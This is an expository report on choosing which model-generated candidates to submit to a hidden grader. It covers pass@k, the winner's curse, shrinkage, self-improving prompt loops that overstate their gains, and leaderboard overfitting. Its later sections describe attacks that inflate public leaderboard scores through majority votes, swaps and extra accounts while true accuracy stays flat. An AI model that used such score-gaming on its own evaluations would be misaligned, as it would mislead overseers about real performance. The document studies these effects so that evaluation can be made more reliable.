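# Choosing What to Submit to a Hidden Grader When Tries Are Limited

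## Many candidates, few submissions and a grader that cannot be seen

A language model generates text by sampling each piece at random from a probability distribution, so a thousand runs on one question can give a thousand different answers. Systems that write programs, solve mathematics problems or analyse data use this variation to raise their success rate by generating many candidate answers and submitting one or a few. They have to choose which to submit before the grader gives its verdict, which may never come.

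Competitive programming shows the problem most clearly. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates DeepMind's program-writing system with *Backspace*, a task from the contest site Codeforces. The input is two strings, s and t. Someone types s one character at a time but may press Backspace instead of typing any given character, which deletes the last remaining character, if there is one. The program must print YES if t can be the result, and NO otherwise. The problem statement includes one example test with four cases: "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb", "aaa" cannot become "aaaa", and "aababa" can become "ababa".

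A program that only checks whether s ends in t gets all four cases in the example test right, but it is wrong. For example, "abc" can become "a" (type a, type b, then press Backspace in place of c), even though "abc" does not end in "a". The contest's judge has more tests, which competitors never see, and the program very probably fails one of them.

Suppose a language model generates N programs for this task, which form the *candidate pool*. A *hidden grader* decides success using tests the system cannot see. The system may submit at most k programs to it, and k is called the *submission budget*. Contests penalize wrong submissions, which is one reason to keep k small. Li and colleagues add that without a cap, a system could exploit the metric by running an unreasonable share of its pool against the hidden tests.

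Before submitting, the system can run any *visible check* it has, such as the example test. It can also rank the candidates by a *proxy score*, a number used in place of the grader's verdict. The number of example tests passed is one proxy score, and the output of a *reward model*, a model trained to rate answers, is another. The system can also run all the programs on the same made-up inputs and group those that give the same outputs into *behavioural clusters*. A cluster's size is some evidence of whether its programs are correct. The *selection rule* is the procedure that uses this information to choose at most k submissions.

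*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) used most of this arrangement before researchers applied it to large language models. Its system translated pseudocode into C++. It could compile up to 100 attempts and run them on public tests, but it had to output a single final program, which then had to pass both the public and hidden tests.

### Pass@k and its relatives

The best-known measure in this field, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k candidates is correct when all k go to the grader. It involves no selection. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took it from Kulal and colleagues and made it standard, along with a better way to estimate it. Generating exactly k programs per problem and checking whether any passes gives a noisy answer. They generated n programs instead, with n at least k (they used 200), counted the c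 correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all k-sized subsets that contain no correct program.

With five programs, two of them correct, and k = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs. C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. This method is unbiased. If each program is correct with probability p, independently of the others, any given set of k programs fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction of sets that fail entirely is an average over all such sets, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. Using the observed success rate of 2/5 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64 instead gives an estimate that is too low on average, because it amounts to drawing with replacement, where the same failed program can be drawn twice.

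Chen and colleagues also interpret pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best of k samples. A contestant has no such oracle and wants to know the *k-from-N success*, the chance that at least one of k submissions chosen from N candidates is correct. AlphaCode's figures are of this type, with ten submissions chosen from as many as a million programs. When k equals N, every candidate is submitted and the two measures are equal, so pass@N is a ceiling for any selection rule. When k = 1, a common rule is *best-of-n*, which generates N candidates and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

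These measures can differ widely. Codex-S, one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 37.7% of the 164 problems in their HumanEval benchmark with a single sample. When they generated 100 samples per problem and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5%. At least one of the 100 samples passed in 77.5% of the problems. Choosing by log-probability therefore gained about 7 of the 40 percentage points that a perfect chooser would have gained.

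The letters n and k count different things in different papers, so a reader has to check each paper's definitions. Li and colleagues write n@k for n submissions from k samples, so their 10@100k means k = 10 and N = 100,000 in this report's notation. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) keeps their order in "pass n@k" and calls the case of one submission "best@k". In *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the k in "best-of-k" is the number of candidates from which a learned verifier picks one answer. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses N for candidates and k for submissions, as this report does, but calls the whole setting "Pass@k".

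The term "pass@1" can be misleading. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, report that their method raises a model's pass@1 on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. The 47.0% is the success rate of a randomly picked program. To reach 65.8%, the method generates 100 programs, has the same model write test cases, and picks a program based on how it and the other programs perform on those tests. This is a form of best-of-n with n = 100, so the result shouldn't be compared with another model's ordinary pass@1.

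### A thousand candidates, sixty survivors

Let N be 1,000 and k be 10. Ten of the thousand programs are correct, and all ten pass the example tests. Of the 990 wrong programs, 940 fail and 50 pass. Those 50 are *false positives*, wrong candidates that a check accepts, and the lazy Backspace program would be one of them. The subset formula gives the chances:

| What the system submits | Chance that at least one is correct |
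|---|---|
| 1 program at random from the pool | 1% |
| 10 programs at random from the pool | 9.6% |
| 1 program at random from the 60 survivors | 16.7% |
| 10 programs at random from the 60 survivors | 86.4% |

Filtering is worth a great deal. A system that submitted blindly would need about 180 submissions to match the last row.

Still, in the third row, five out of six survivors are wrong even though the example tests reject 95% of the wrong programs. This is because wrong programs were 99 times as common as correct ones before the tests. The share of correct candidates among those that pass, called the *survivor precision*, is one in six here. It depends on the difficulty of the problem as much as on the quality of the tests. If the pool had held one correct program instead of ten, with the same 50 false positives, the precision would be 1 in 51 and submitting ten random survivors would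 succeed 20% of the time.

A bigger pool does not help by itself either. If N doubles to 2,000 at the same rates, 20 correct and 100 wrong programs survive. A randomly chosen survivor is still correct 17% of the time, and ten random picks include a correct program 85% of the time, very slightly less often than before. More candidates help on problems where a smaller pool might contain no correct program. Once the pool contains several, any further gain has to come from distinguishing the correct survivors from the wrong ones.

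Clustering is one way to do that. In the example, if the ten correct programs behave alike and the fifty wrong ones scatter into groups of two or three, one submission from the largest cluster solves the problem. If thirty of the wrong programs instead share the same mistake, the largest cluster is wrong. A system with k = 1 then fails, but one with k = 2 could still succeed by submitting a program from the next-largest cluster.

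### Where the failures come from

A run can fail because the pool contains no correct candidate, or because it contains one but the selection rule picks an incorrect one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the success rate of a single submission as the chance that the pool contains a correct candidate (coverage) times the chance that the submission is correct given that the pool contains one (conversion). In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) apply the same identity to long-running agents and call failed runs "coverage-bound" or "selection-bound". A better selection rule cannot fix a coverage-bound run, because the pool has no correct candidate to select.

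Failures sometimes come almost entirely from poor coverage, meaning that no candidate is correct. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a method that picks an answer by comparing candidates in pairs. GPT-5.2 generated the candidates for problems from HMMT, a mathematics contest for school students, and 57% of the pools contained no correct answer. The method passed over a correct answer in only 1.1% of the pools.

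Selection loses more correct answers in other systems, but a conversion rate, the share of pools containing a correct candidate in which the selector picks one, should be compared with the rate for random choice. *GRACE* (2026) presents a system that answers questions about data tables by choosing from four candidates for each question. Of 263 pools, 204 held a correct candidate, and the selector chose a correct one in 176 of those, or 86%. A random pick would have been right in about 81% of the same 204 pools, because most of their candidates were correct. When every candidate was wrong, the guardrail meant to reject such pools did so only 10% of the time.

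The programming results of Yang and colleagues need the same careful reading. Across five models and 100 tasks, with three programs per pool, 457 pools contained a correct program, and choosing by the public examples picked a correct one in 453 of them. But 359 of those pools contained no wrong program. In the other 98, choosing by the public examples was right 94 times. Asking the model that wrote the programs to judge them, and taking the first available program whenever it gave no usable answer, was right 78 times, so the examples did help. Correct programs were also far more common in these pools than in the running example, where one candidate in a hundred is correct.

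Conversion can fail because the judging step returns no usable choice, as well as because the judge chooses badly. One of the five models, GLM-5, produced a correct program for 88 tasks but submitted a correct one for only 55 when it judged its own candidates. In 27 of the 33 lost cases, the judging step returned no usable choice. Using the public examples to choose from the same pools gave 87 correct submissions.

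The grader is the other source of failure, and it has the opposite effect on the score, because accepting a wrong program makes a system look better. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) audited 20,375 programs that the Japanese contest site AtCoder had accepted. A coding agent used the problem statement and one reference solution to write inputs meant to break such programs. It saw neither the official tests nor the programs. A failure counted only if the input was legal and independently written solutions established the correct output. The agent exposed 589 faulty programs, 2.9% of the total, and five agents together exposed 906. The true number could be higher, since all five may have missed some. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) gives a small example in which two programs that a benchmark had marked correct print different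 answers, 159 and 167, for the same valid input.

Research benchmarks have often been much more likely than contest judges to accept wrong programs. Li and colleagues took 50 problems from each of several datasets, inspected one accepted program per problem by hand, and estimated that 30% of accepted programs were wrong on HumanEval and 60% on APPS, another collection of coding problems. On their own dataset, generating extra tests and discarding poorly tested problems cut the rate from 62% to 4%. So a figure like the 77.5% for Codex-S also counts any wrong programs that passed HumanEval's seven or eight tests per problem.

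Stricter tests can also reject valid patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an effort to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Before reaching that result, the people who wrote the new tests had to revise or remove some of them in 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests required behaviour specific to the reference fix, which a valid alternative need not share. The final tests are a better grader, but some of the 2,184 rejections may still be wrong.

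When the true verdict is scarce, a selection rule cannot observe correctness, so it optimizes a stand-in. Filtering on the example tests favours any program that passes them, including the lazy Backspace program. Picking the largest cluster favours behaviour that the model produces often, and best-of-n favours whatever the proxy score rewards. These stand-ins may track correctness well or badly, and choosing the maximum makes their errors matter more. The top score among a thousand noisy ones is probably partly due to luck, so the winner's true quality tends to be lower than its score, an effect known as the *winner's curse*. If the score is flawed enough, stronger selection can even make the chosen answers worse while their scores keep rising, which is called *over-optimization*.

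## 1971–2006: why the best-looking option disappoints

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining bid for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico and won almost everything it bid on. Ed Capen, who worked in its research department, later told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that the purchases strained the company's budget for a couple of years. Management asked the researchers for a better way to bid. In their first attempt, geologists lowered the estimated odds of finding oil, geophysicists shrank the targets, and Capen's colleague Bill Campbell took off about another 30%, each without knowing about the others' cuts. The resulting bids were so low that Atlantic bought nothing.

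In "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations" (1971), Capen, Campbell and Clapp explained why oil companies had found poor returns when they reviewed their records in the Gulf. They wrote that, excluding the cheap land of the years before 1950, the Gulf had "paid off at something less than the local credit union". Thaler (1988) quotes that line in *The Winner's Curse* and sets out the argument behind it. Suppose a tract is worth the same to every company, and each company's experts estimate its value with errors that average zero. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win. A company therefore tends to win the tracts it has overvalued, so its estimates for those it wins are too high on average, even if its estimates for all tracts are right on average. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) put this hypothesis into a formal model and found that it holds much more generally.

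More rivals make the problem worse. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a company that wins a tract against 50 others should feel "ill." They recommended bidding well below the estimate and used a simulation of 20,000 trials to work out how far below. According to AAPG Explorer, the resulting rule was to bid about 30% of the estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

The field evidence is suggestive, but economists have often hotly debated whether the winner's curse exists in real markets, according to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, Thaler reports, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The gap shows how far apart the bidders were, but not that anyone bid irrationally. Walter Mead and colleagues later examined 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and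 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues made different assumptions about prices and interest rates and found profits, but they also found that 12 of the 18 regular bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

This effect is easier to produce in a classroom. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each jar worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

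Thaler distinguishes a harsher version of the winner's curse, in which the winner loses money, from a milder one, in which the winner may make a profit but a smaller one than estimated. The milder version also applies to choosing among candidate answers, where the chosen answer can be well worth having and still be worse than its score indicates.

### The same curse without an auction

One person comparing many options is in much the same position as many companies bidding for one tract, because in both cases the highest of several noisy estimates determines the outcome. J. Richard Harrison and James March studied such decisions in their 1984 paper "Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises". A postdecision surprise is the difference between an option's actual value and the value the decision maker expected. They argued that people who choose by their estimates should expect more disappointment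 than elation, even if those estimates are unbiased.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its second name and proved it as a theorem. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints their opening examples and gives a short proof. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus truth) is at least as large. Errors in the estimates don't affect which option is best, so the best option's error averages zero, and the winner's error must average zero or more.

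The proof assumes only that each estimate is unbiased. The errors do not have to be normally distributed, equal or independent. The proof does not give the size of the effect, so Smith and Winkler used examples to show it. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With four options it averages 1.03, and with ten, 1.54.

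Errors do less harm when the options share them. Take two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser takes it. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's estimate is right on average. Candidate programs scored on the same few tests fall between these two cases, since an easy set of tests raises all their scores together.

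### How large the effect is

Suppose the true values of N candidates vary around zero with variance τ², and each measurement adds independent noise with variance σ². If both follow the normal distribution, so do the measurements, with variance τ² + σ². The highest of them then averages

winner's measurement = m(N) × √(τ² + σ²),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. To find m(N), let Φ(x) be the chance that one draw falls below x. The maximum falls below x only if all N draws do, which has probability Φ(x)^N. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, N Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x), where φ is the standard normal density, and m(N) is the integral of x times that density. The integral has no simple formula for large N, but a computer evaluates it easily: m(N) is 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. The common approximation √(2 ln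 N) is too high at these sizes. It gives 3.03 for N = 100.

Only part of the winner's lead is real. Among candidates that measure y, the average true value is λy, where

λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

is the *shrinkage factor*, the share of the variance in the measurements that comes from real differences. The same holds for a winner that measures y. Under these assumptions, its measurement already contains everything the data show about its value, and the fact that the others measured lower adds nothing. The winner is therefore worth λ times its measurement on average, and the rest, m(N) × σ²/√(τ² + σ²), is luck.

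With τ = σ = 1, λ is one half, and the averages are:

| Candidates (N) | Winner's measurement | Winner's true value | Best true value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As the number of candidates N grows, so do the winner's true value and the amount by which its score overstates that value. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds less true value than the first few candidates did, but in this model a larger pool never makes the winner worse. The winner's curse alone therefore doesn't cause over-optimization, in which the chosen answers get worse as the pool grows. Over-optimization requires a score with systematic flaws, or noise with heavier tails than the true values have.

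Noisier measurements widen the gap quickly. If σ is 3 instead of 1, the winner of 100 measures 7.93 and is worth 0.79.

### A biased estimate and a bad choice

In the table, the winner of 100 candidates scores twice its true value, but no other choice would be better on average. The same λ applies to every candidate, so the correction lowers all the high scores without changing their order. A system that has to submit exactly one answer can skip the correction. Other decisions require it, such as whether an answer is good enough to submit at all, or what success rate to promise a customer.

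In Smith and Winkler's examples, the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the three options move apart. It is largest, at 0.85, when all three are worth zero and no choice can be wrong. When the true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ, with Δ = 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. With Δ = 2, the figures are 92% and 0.21. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the 0.54 and 0.21, after fixing a simulation error. The 2006 paper had 0.22 and 0.05, and these wrong figures still appear in circulating copies, including Ben-Haim's notes.

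When some options are measured with more noise than others, the option with the highest measurement can itself be a bad choice. Suppose one option is known to be worth exactly 1, and 100 others are worth nothing but are measured with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of those 100 measurements is 2.51 on average. Someone who picks the highest measurement overall gets the option worth 1 only if all 100 others measure below 1, which happens about three times in a hundred million.

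The same situation can arise when programs are run on different numbers of tests. Suppose a good program has passed 95 of 100 tests, and 100 bad programs, each with a 50% chance of passing any given test, have been run on only three. About a dozen of the bad programs will pass all three, so ranking by pass rate puts them above the good one.

### What shrinkage needs to know

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, a distribution that describes what such options are usually worth. With normal distributions, the corrected value of an option that measures y is

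μ + λ(y − μ),

where μ is the prior mean and λ now uses that option's own noise. An option measured precisely keeps nearly all of its score, and one measured badly moves most of the way back to μ. The decision maker then picks the highest corrected value. If the prior is right, this removes the disappointment completely. The corrected value is the average true value over all cases with the same data, and the choice depends only on the data, so the selected option is worth its corrected value on average.

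The prior has to be about right, though. In the example of the sure option, a chooser who knows that the noisy options are all worthless sets τ to 0, shrinks their measurements to zero and takes the sure 1. A chooser who instead believes that their true values vary with τ = 1 will halve each measurement, so any measurement above 2 beats the sure option. At least one of the hundred exceeds 2 about 90% of the time. With τ = 0.5, the factor λ is 0.2 and a noisy option has to measure more than 5 to win, which at least one of the hundred does about three times in 100,000. A very wide prior makes λ nearly 1 and corrects almost nothing.

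The pool of options provides evidence about τ, because the measurements should have variance τ² + σ². If a hundred options are all worthless, their measurements will have a variance of about 1. The known noise accounts for all of it, so the estimate of τ² will be near zero. Hierarchical Bayesian models estimate the prior from the options in this way. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that its author and colleagues published a similar hierarchical analysis a year after Smith and Winkler, and that other papers have cited that analysis three times in the 20 years since.

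This still requires knowing how noisy each measurement is, which errors the options share, and whether the options are alike enough for one prior to fit them all. Ben-Haim objects that decision makers often have no source for these distributions. One alternative in the notes is to set a minimum acceptable value and pick the option that would still reach it under the largest error, measured in units of each option's own uncertainty. If the minimum is 0.5, a noisy option that measures 2.51 can tolerate an error of two units, and the sure option can tolerate any number. This method doesn't require a prior, but its choice depends on the minimum. If the minimum is 1.5, the sure option can't reach it and a worthless one wins.

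### Several submissions and a noisy grader

With a budget of k submissions, the system can send its k highest-scoring candidates. For 100 candidates and τ = σ = 1, the average score is 3.55 for the top candidate, 3.04 for the second and 1.85 for the tenth. Their true values average half that, so the inflation falls from 1.77 to 1.52 to 0.92. Lower-ranked candidates needed less luck to reach their rank, but they are also worth less, so submitting the top k still gives the highest average value. It may not give the best chance that at least one is correct, because ten near-copies of the same program tend to fail together.

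If the grader is exact, the best of the k submissions is as good as its score. If the grader is noisy and reports only the best score, it adds a second round of selection after the choice of what to submit, and the reported score tends to be too high. Suppose ten submitted candidates had identical measurements. Their true values still vary around their common expected value, with variance τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²), or one half in this example. If the grader adds noise with variance 1, the best of the ten scores is on average 1.88 above that expected value, but the true value of the candidate with that score is on average only 0.63 above it. Competition leaderboards that show each team's best attempt have this problem.

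The same thing happens with pass-or-fail verdicts. If a grader accepts each wrong program with 3% probability, independently, a system that submits ten wrong programs has a 26% chance of getting at least one accepted. Correcting the proxy scores doesn't fix this, because the error is in the grader. Running the accepted program on new tests would expose the error.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

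Systems that improve themselves make this kind of selection repeatedly. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instruction. In each generation, the loop gives the model the current instruction and four examples of failures, and the model writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a small *selection set* of n tasks and keeps the best if it beats the current instruction. For a single generation on fresh tasks, Hu and Tang derived the same overstatement as above, plus a term for the error that all four versions share because the loop compares them with the same current instruction.

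Accepting only rewrites that score higher than the current instruction makes the bias larger when most changes are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers true accuracy by e, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. The noise averages zero over all such rewrites, but the loop accepts one only when the noise exceeds e. This happens 16% of the time, and the noise then averages 1.53e. An accepted rewrite therefore seems to gain about half of e when it actually loses e. This is close to what happens in practice. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting.

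Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run of the main study. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in four settings covering three kinds of task: classifying questions (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They ran each version of the loop eight times per setting and measured true accuracy on 600 tasks not used for selection. With 16 selection tasks, the loop's final score exceeded its true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy ended 0.6 points below that of the starting instruction, a difference well within the noise.

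In an analysis done after the fact, the theory predicted the average bias well. For 72 changes accepted in the first generation, before the selection set was reused, the average overstatement with 16 tasks was 9.1 points, and the theory predicted 9.0. For individual settings, the predictions were off by several points in both directions.

Increasing the selection set from 16 to 256 tasks raised the true gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. It brought no clear improvement on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than about 3 points. Two stricter acceptance rules showed no sign of an advantage over the plain keep-if-better rule. One applied Bayesian shrinkage, using a prior from earlier runs, and ended 2.1 points lower with 16 tasks. The other chose on half the selection set, confirmed on the other half, and ended 1.6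 points lower. Neither overall difference is statistically clear. Shrinkage is the best rule for one decision on fresh data with a known prior, but these loops reuse the same tasks for 20 generations.

Measuring the outcome separately did work. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection, which took a tenth as much scoring as the candidates needed in a 16-task loop. The separate measurement removed the average bias from the reported gain. Its typical error was 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 for the loop's own scores. Since many real gains are no bigger than 5.7 points, judging a small improvement reliably takes a few hundred tasks.

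### When the curse protects an audit

An option selected partly by luck is hard to beat on the tasks used to select it. Hu and Tang saw signs of this. With 16 selection tasks, changes that replaced an already selected instruction overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points Hu and Tang's theory predicted for fresh tasks.

Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, apply the same effect to testing model updates. A team trains several versions of a model, and the one that scores highest on a validation set becomes the "parent". The team then trains an update of the parent, the "child", and wants to know whether it is really better. The measured gain is the child's score minus the parent's, and luck tends to inflate the parent's score. If the child inherits less of that luck than the parent had, reusing the old validation set makes the measured gain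 too low on average, so a bad update is less likely to look good.

Reusing old tasks also takes fewer model runs, because the team already has the parent's answers. With 256 new runs, it can compare the two models on 256 old tasks. Fresh tasks require running both models, so the same number of runs would cover only 128.

The test uses only tasks where the child and parent models differ. If the child is no better than its parent, such a task is no more likely to be a repair (the child right, the parent wrong) than a regression. The test therefore calculates the probability that fair coin flips would give at least as many repairs as were observed, and approves the update if that probability is 5% or less. With ten such tasks, nine repairs are enough (1.1%) but eight are not (5.5%). Chen and Li prove that a child that is no better than its parent passes at most 5% of the time, even after the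 parent has been selected and even if the competing models tend to fail on the same tasks.

In two experiments with mixtures of good and harmful updates, the test led to higher accuracy than always updating, by 1.92 points on a word-inflection task and 16.80 points on Banking77. It also led to higher accuracy than never updating, by 4.51 and 5.37 points respectively. Neither experiment showed it to be more accurate than a well-calibrated test on fresh tasks with the same budget. The parent's luck blocks some good updates as well as bad ones, which can cancel the benefit of the extra comparisons.

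The proof also requires the team to fix the training recipe, data and random seeds for every possible update before anyone sees the validation scores. Chen and Li give an example in which the team uses those scores to choose the child as well, and the 5% guarantee fails.

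## 2015–2019: rationing access to a hidden test set

Teams in a machine-learning competition can submit many times and see a score after each attempt. They can then use the scores to decide what to try next, which adds a new problem to the winner's curse. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. Netflix kept about three million ratings secret, using half for a running leaderboard and half to pick the winner (Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, 2021).

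Kaggle, a competition platform founded in 2010, works similarly. Teams download the test examples without the answers and submit predictions for all of them. Kaggle shows the scores for one part of the test set on a public leaderboard and hides the scores for the other, private part until the end. The private part protects the final ranking, but the public scores can still drift upwards. This drift is called *adaptive overfitting*. Earlier scores on a test set shape later submissions, so those submissions do better on that test set than on new data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reports that Kaggle dealt with this mainly by limiting how often teams could resubmit, and to some extent by rounding the scores.

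### Climbing the leaderboard with random guesses

Suppose the public test set has 1,000 yes-or-no labels. An attacker submits a random list of answers, which gets about half of them right. If the score is above 50%, the attacker keeps the list. If it is below 50%, the attacker flips every answer, which puts the list above 50%. After repeating this for a thousand lists, the attacker takes the most common answer for each label and submits the result.

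Each list, after any flipping, is right on 51.3% of the labels on average, by luck. On a given label, right votes therefore outnumber wrong ones by about 25 on average across the thousand lists, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the majority is right 79% of the time. Zheng (2015) simulated this attack in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, and the score rose from 50% to 80% within a thousand submissions. On any other labels, the final submission is still right half the time.

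Blum and Hardt introduced the attack in a slightly different form, which discards the below-average lists instead of flipping them. They tried it on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attack badly inflated the public score, but accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. The attacker doesn't need to know which labels are public. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, doesn't stop the attack, which works whenever the rounding is finer than about 1/√n for n public labels. For 4,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points.

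### Fixed and adaptive submissions

If a team fixes all k submissions before seeing any score, the danger is small. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that a single score on n examples misses the true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). Adding up these chances for k submissions gives

chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n).

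The error therefore grows only as √(log k / n). With 4,000 labels, there is a 95% probability that all the scores of a thousand fixed submissions are within 3.6 points of their true values. For a million submissions, the margin is 4.7 points.

The majority vote depends on the earlier scores, so it is not fixed. With 4,000 labels, submitting a thousand random lists and then one vote would give a public score of about 65%, 15 points too high. In general, Hardt and Recht show that the attack causes an error of at least order √(k/n), for k up to n. They also show that no strategy can push the error above order √(k·log(n+1)/n), so the attack is close to the worst case.

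That upper limit follows from counting the submissions a team could make. A score on n labels can take n + 1 values, so if a team always responds to the same scores in the same way, each submission can lead to at most n + 1 different next submissions. Over k rounds, these form a tree of at most about (n+1)^k submissions. The tree doesn't depend on the test labels, so the bound for fixed submissions applies to all the submissions in it, with (n+1)^k in place of k. Giving less feedback shrinks the tree and so tightens the bound.

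### The Ladder and the attacks on it

Blum and Hardt shrank the tree by publishing less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, tracks only the best result so far. The organizer chooses a step size η and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's error rate on the public test set.
2. If it is lower than the published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
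3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

A submission slightly better than the best gets the same reply as one that is much worse. The published best can improve only about 1/η times, so a short list of the rounds when it changed, with the new values, describes the whole history. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable η, the published best stays within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best with high probability, however the team uses the feedback. This bound depends on the number of submissions, k, only through its logarithm. But precision improves slowly with more data. By Zheng's rule of thumb, a precision of 0.1 takes about a thousand labels and 0.01 takes about a million. No leaderboard can do better than order √(log k / n), even when the submissions are fixed in advance.

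Because η is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also offered a version that sets the step automatically. The step is the standard deviation of the label-by-label differences between the new submission's errors and those of the current best, divided by √n. This version withstood the voting attack in their simulation. They also ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, where it changed the top ten only slightly, by amounts that were not statistically significant.

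Zheng broke the automatic version with an attack that starts with half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero in each new submission. The standard deviation between two submissions that differ on only two labels is tiny, which makes the required step about 1.41/n. A swap that corrects both labels improves the score by 2/n, which exceeds that step, so the attacker learns two answers. Zheng recommended a fixed rounding precision instead. Extra accounts are harder to stop. With M accounts, Zheng's bound on the error grows like the cube root of M, and a team that opens a new account for every submission gets the same feedback as on an ordinary leaderboard.

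The Ladder also reveals which submission set a new record. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, exploited this in a simulation with 1,000 input variables unrelated to the outcome. Their attacker submits one model per variable, keeps the variable that produced the last improvement, and then tries it with each of the others. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the public error had fallen to about 0.4, while the expected error on new data was about 1. The simulated dataset had only 120 samples in total, split three ways.

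Their repair computes the published score from a few random resamples of the test data, so that noise hides the record-setting submission. An attacker can average the noise away by submitting the same model repeatedly, so they still recommended capping submissions or checking for duplicates. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) also used randomness to reduce the guaranteed error to order 1/n^0.4. It proved that a class of algorithms that includes the original Ladder cannot guarantee an error below order 1/n^(1/3).

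### What happened on Kaggle

Real competitors mostly don't submit random guesses. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and private scores of submissions to 120 Kaggle competitions. Teams had no feedback from the private part of the test set, so a public score well above the private one would suggest adaptive overfitting.

Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting to the public test sets. Private scores generally rose along with public ones. In the four accuracy-based competitions with the most submissions, the two scores differed by about one percentage point at most, even among the top tenth of submissions. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large average gaps, and all five had other problems. One had a data split that made the public and private sets differ. Another had a public test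 set of 90 examples, and a third had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

The largest of these competitions received 35,247 submissions on 249,344 public examples. If all the submissions had been fixed in advance, all the scores would have been within about half a percentage point of their true values with 95% probability. The voting attack, with the same number of submissions and yes-or-no labels, would have gained about 12 points. Competitors therefore overfit far less than they could have.

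The Kaggle results showed some signs of mild overfitting. Gaps between public and private scores were often larger than a random split would produce, especially among the top submissions, although similar models scored on the same split can also cause this. Roelofs and colleagues questioned whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. Their evidence can't settle that, because Kaggle was already limiting resubmissions.

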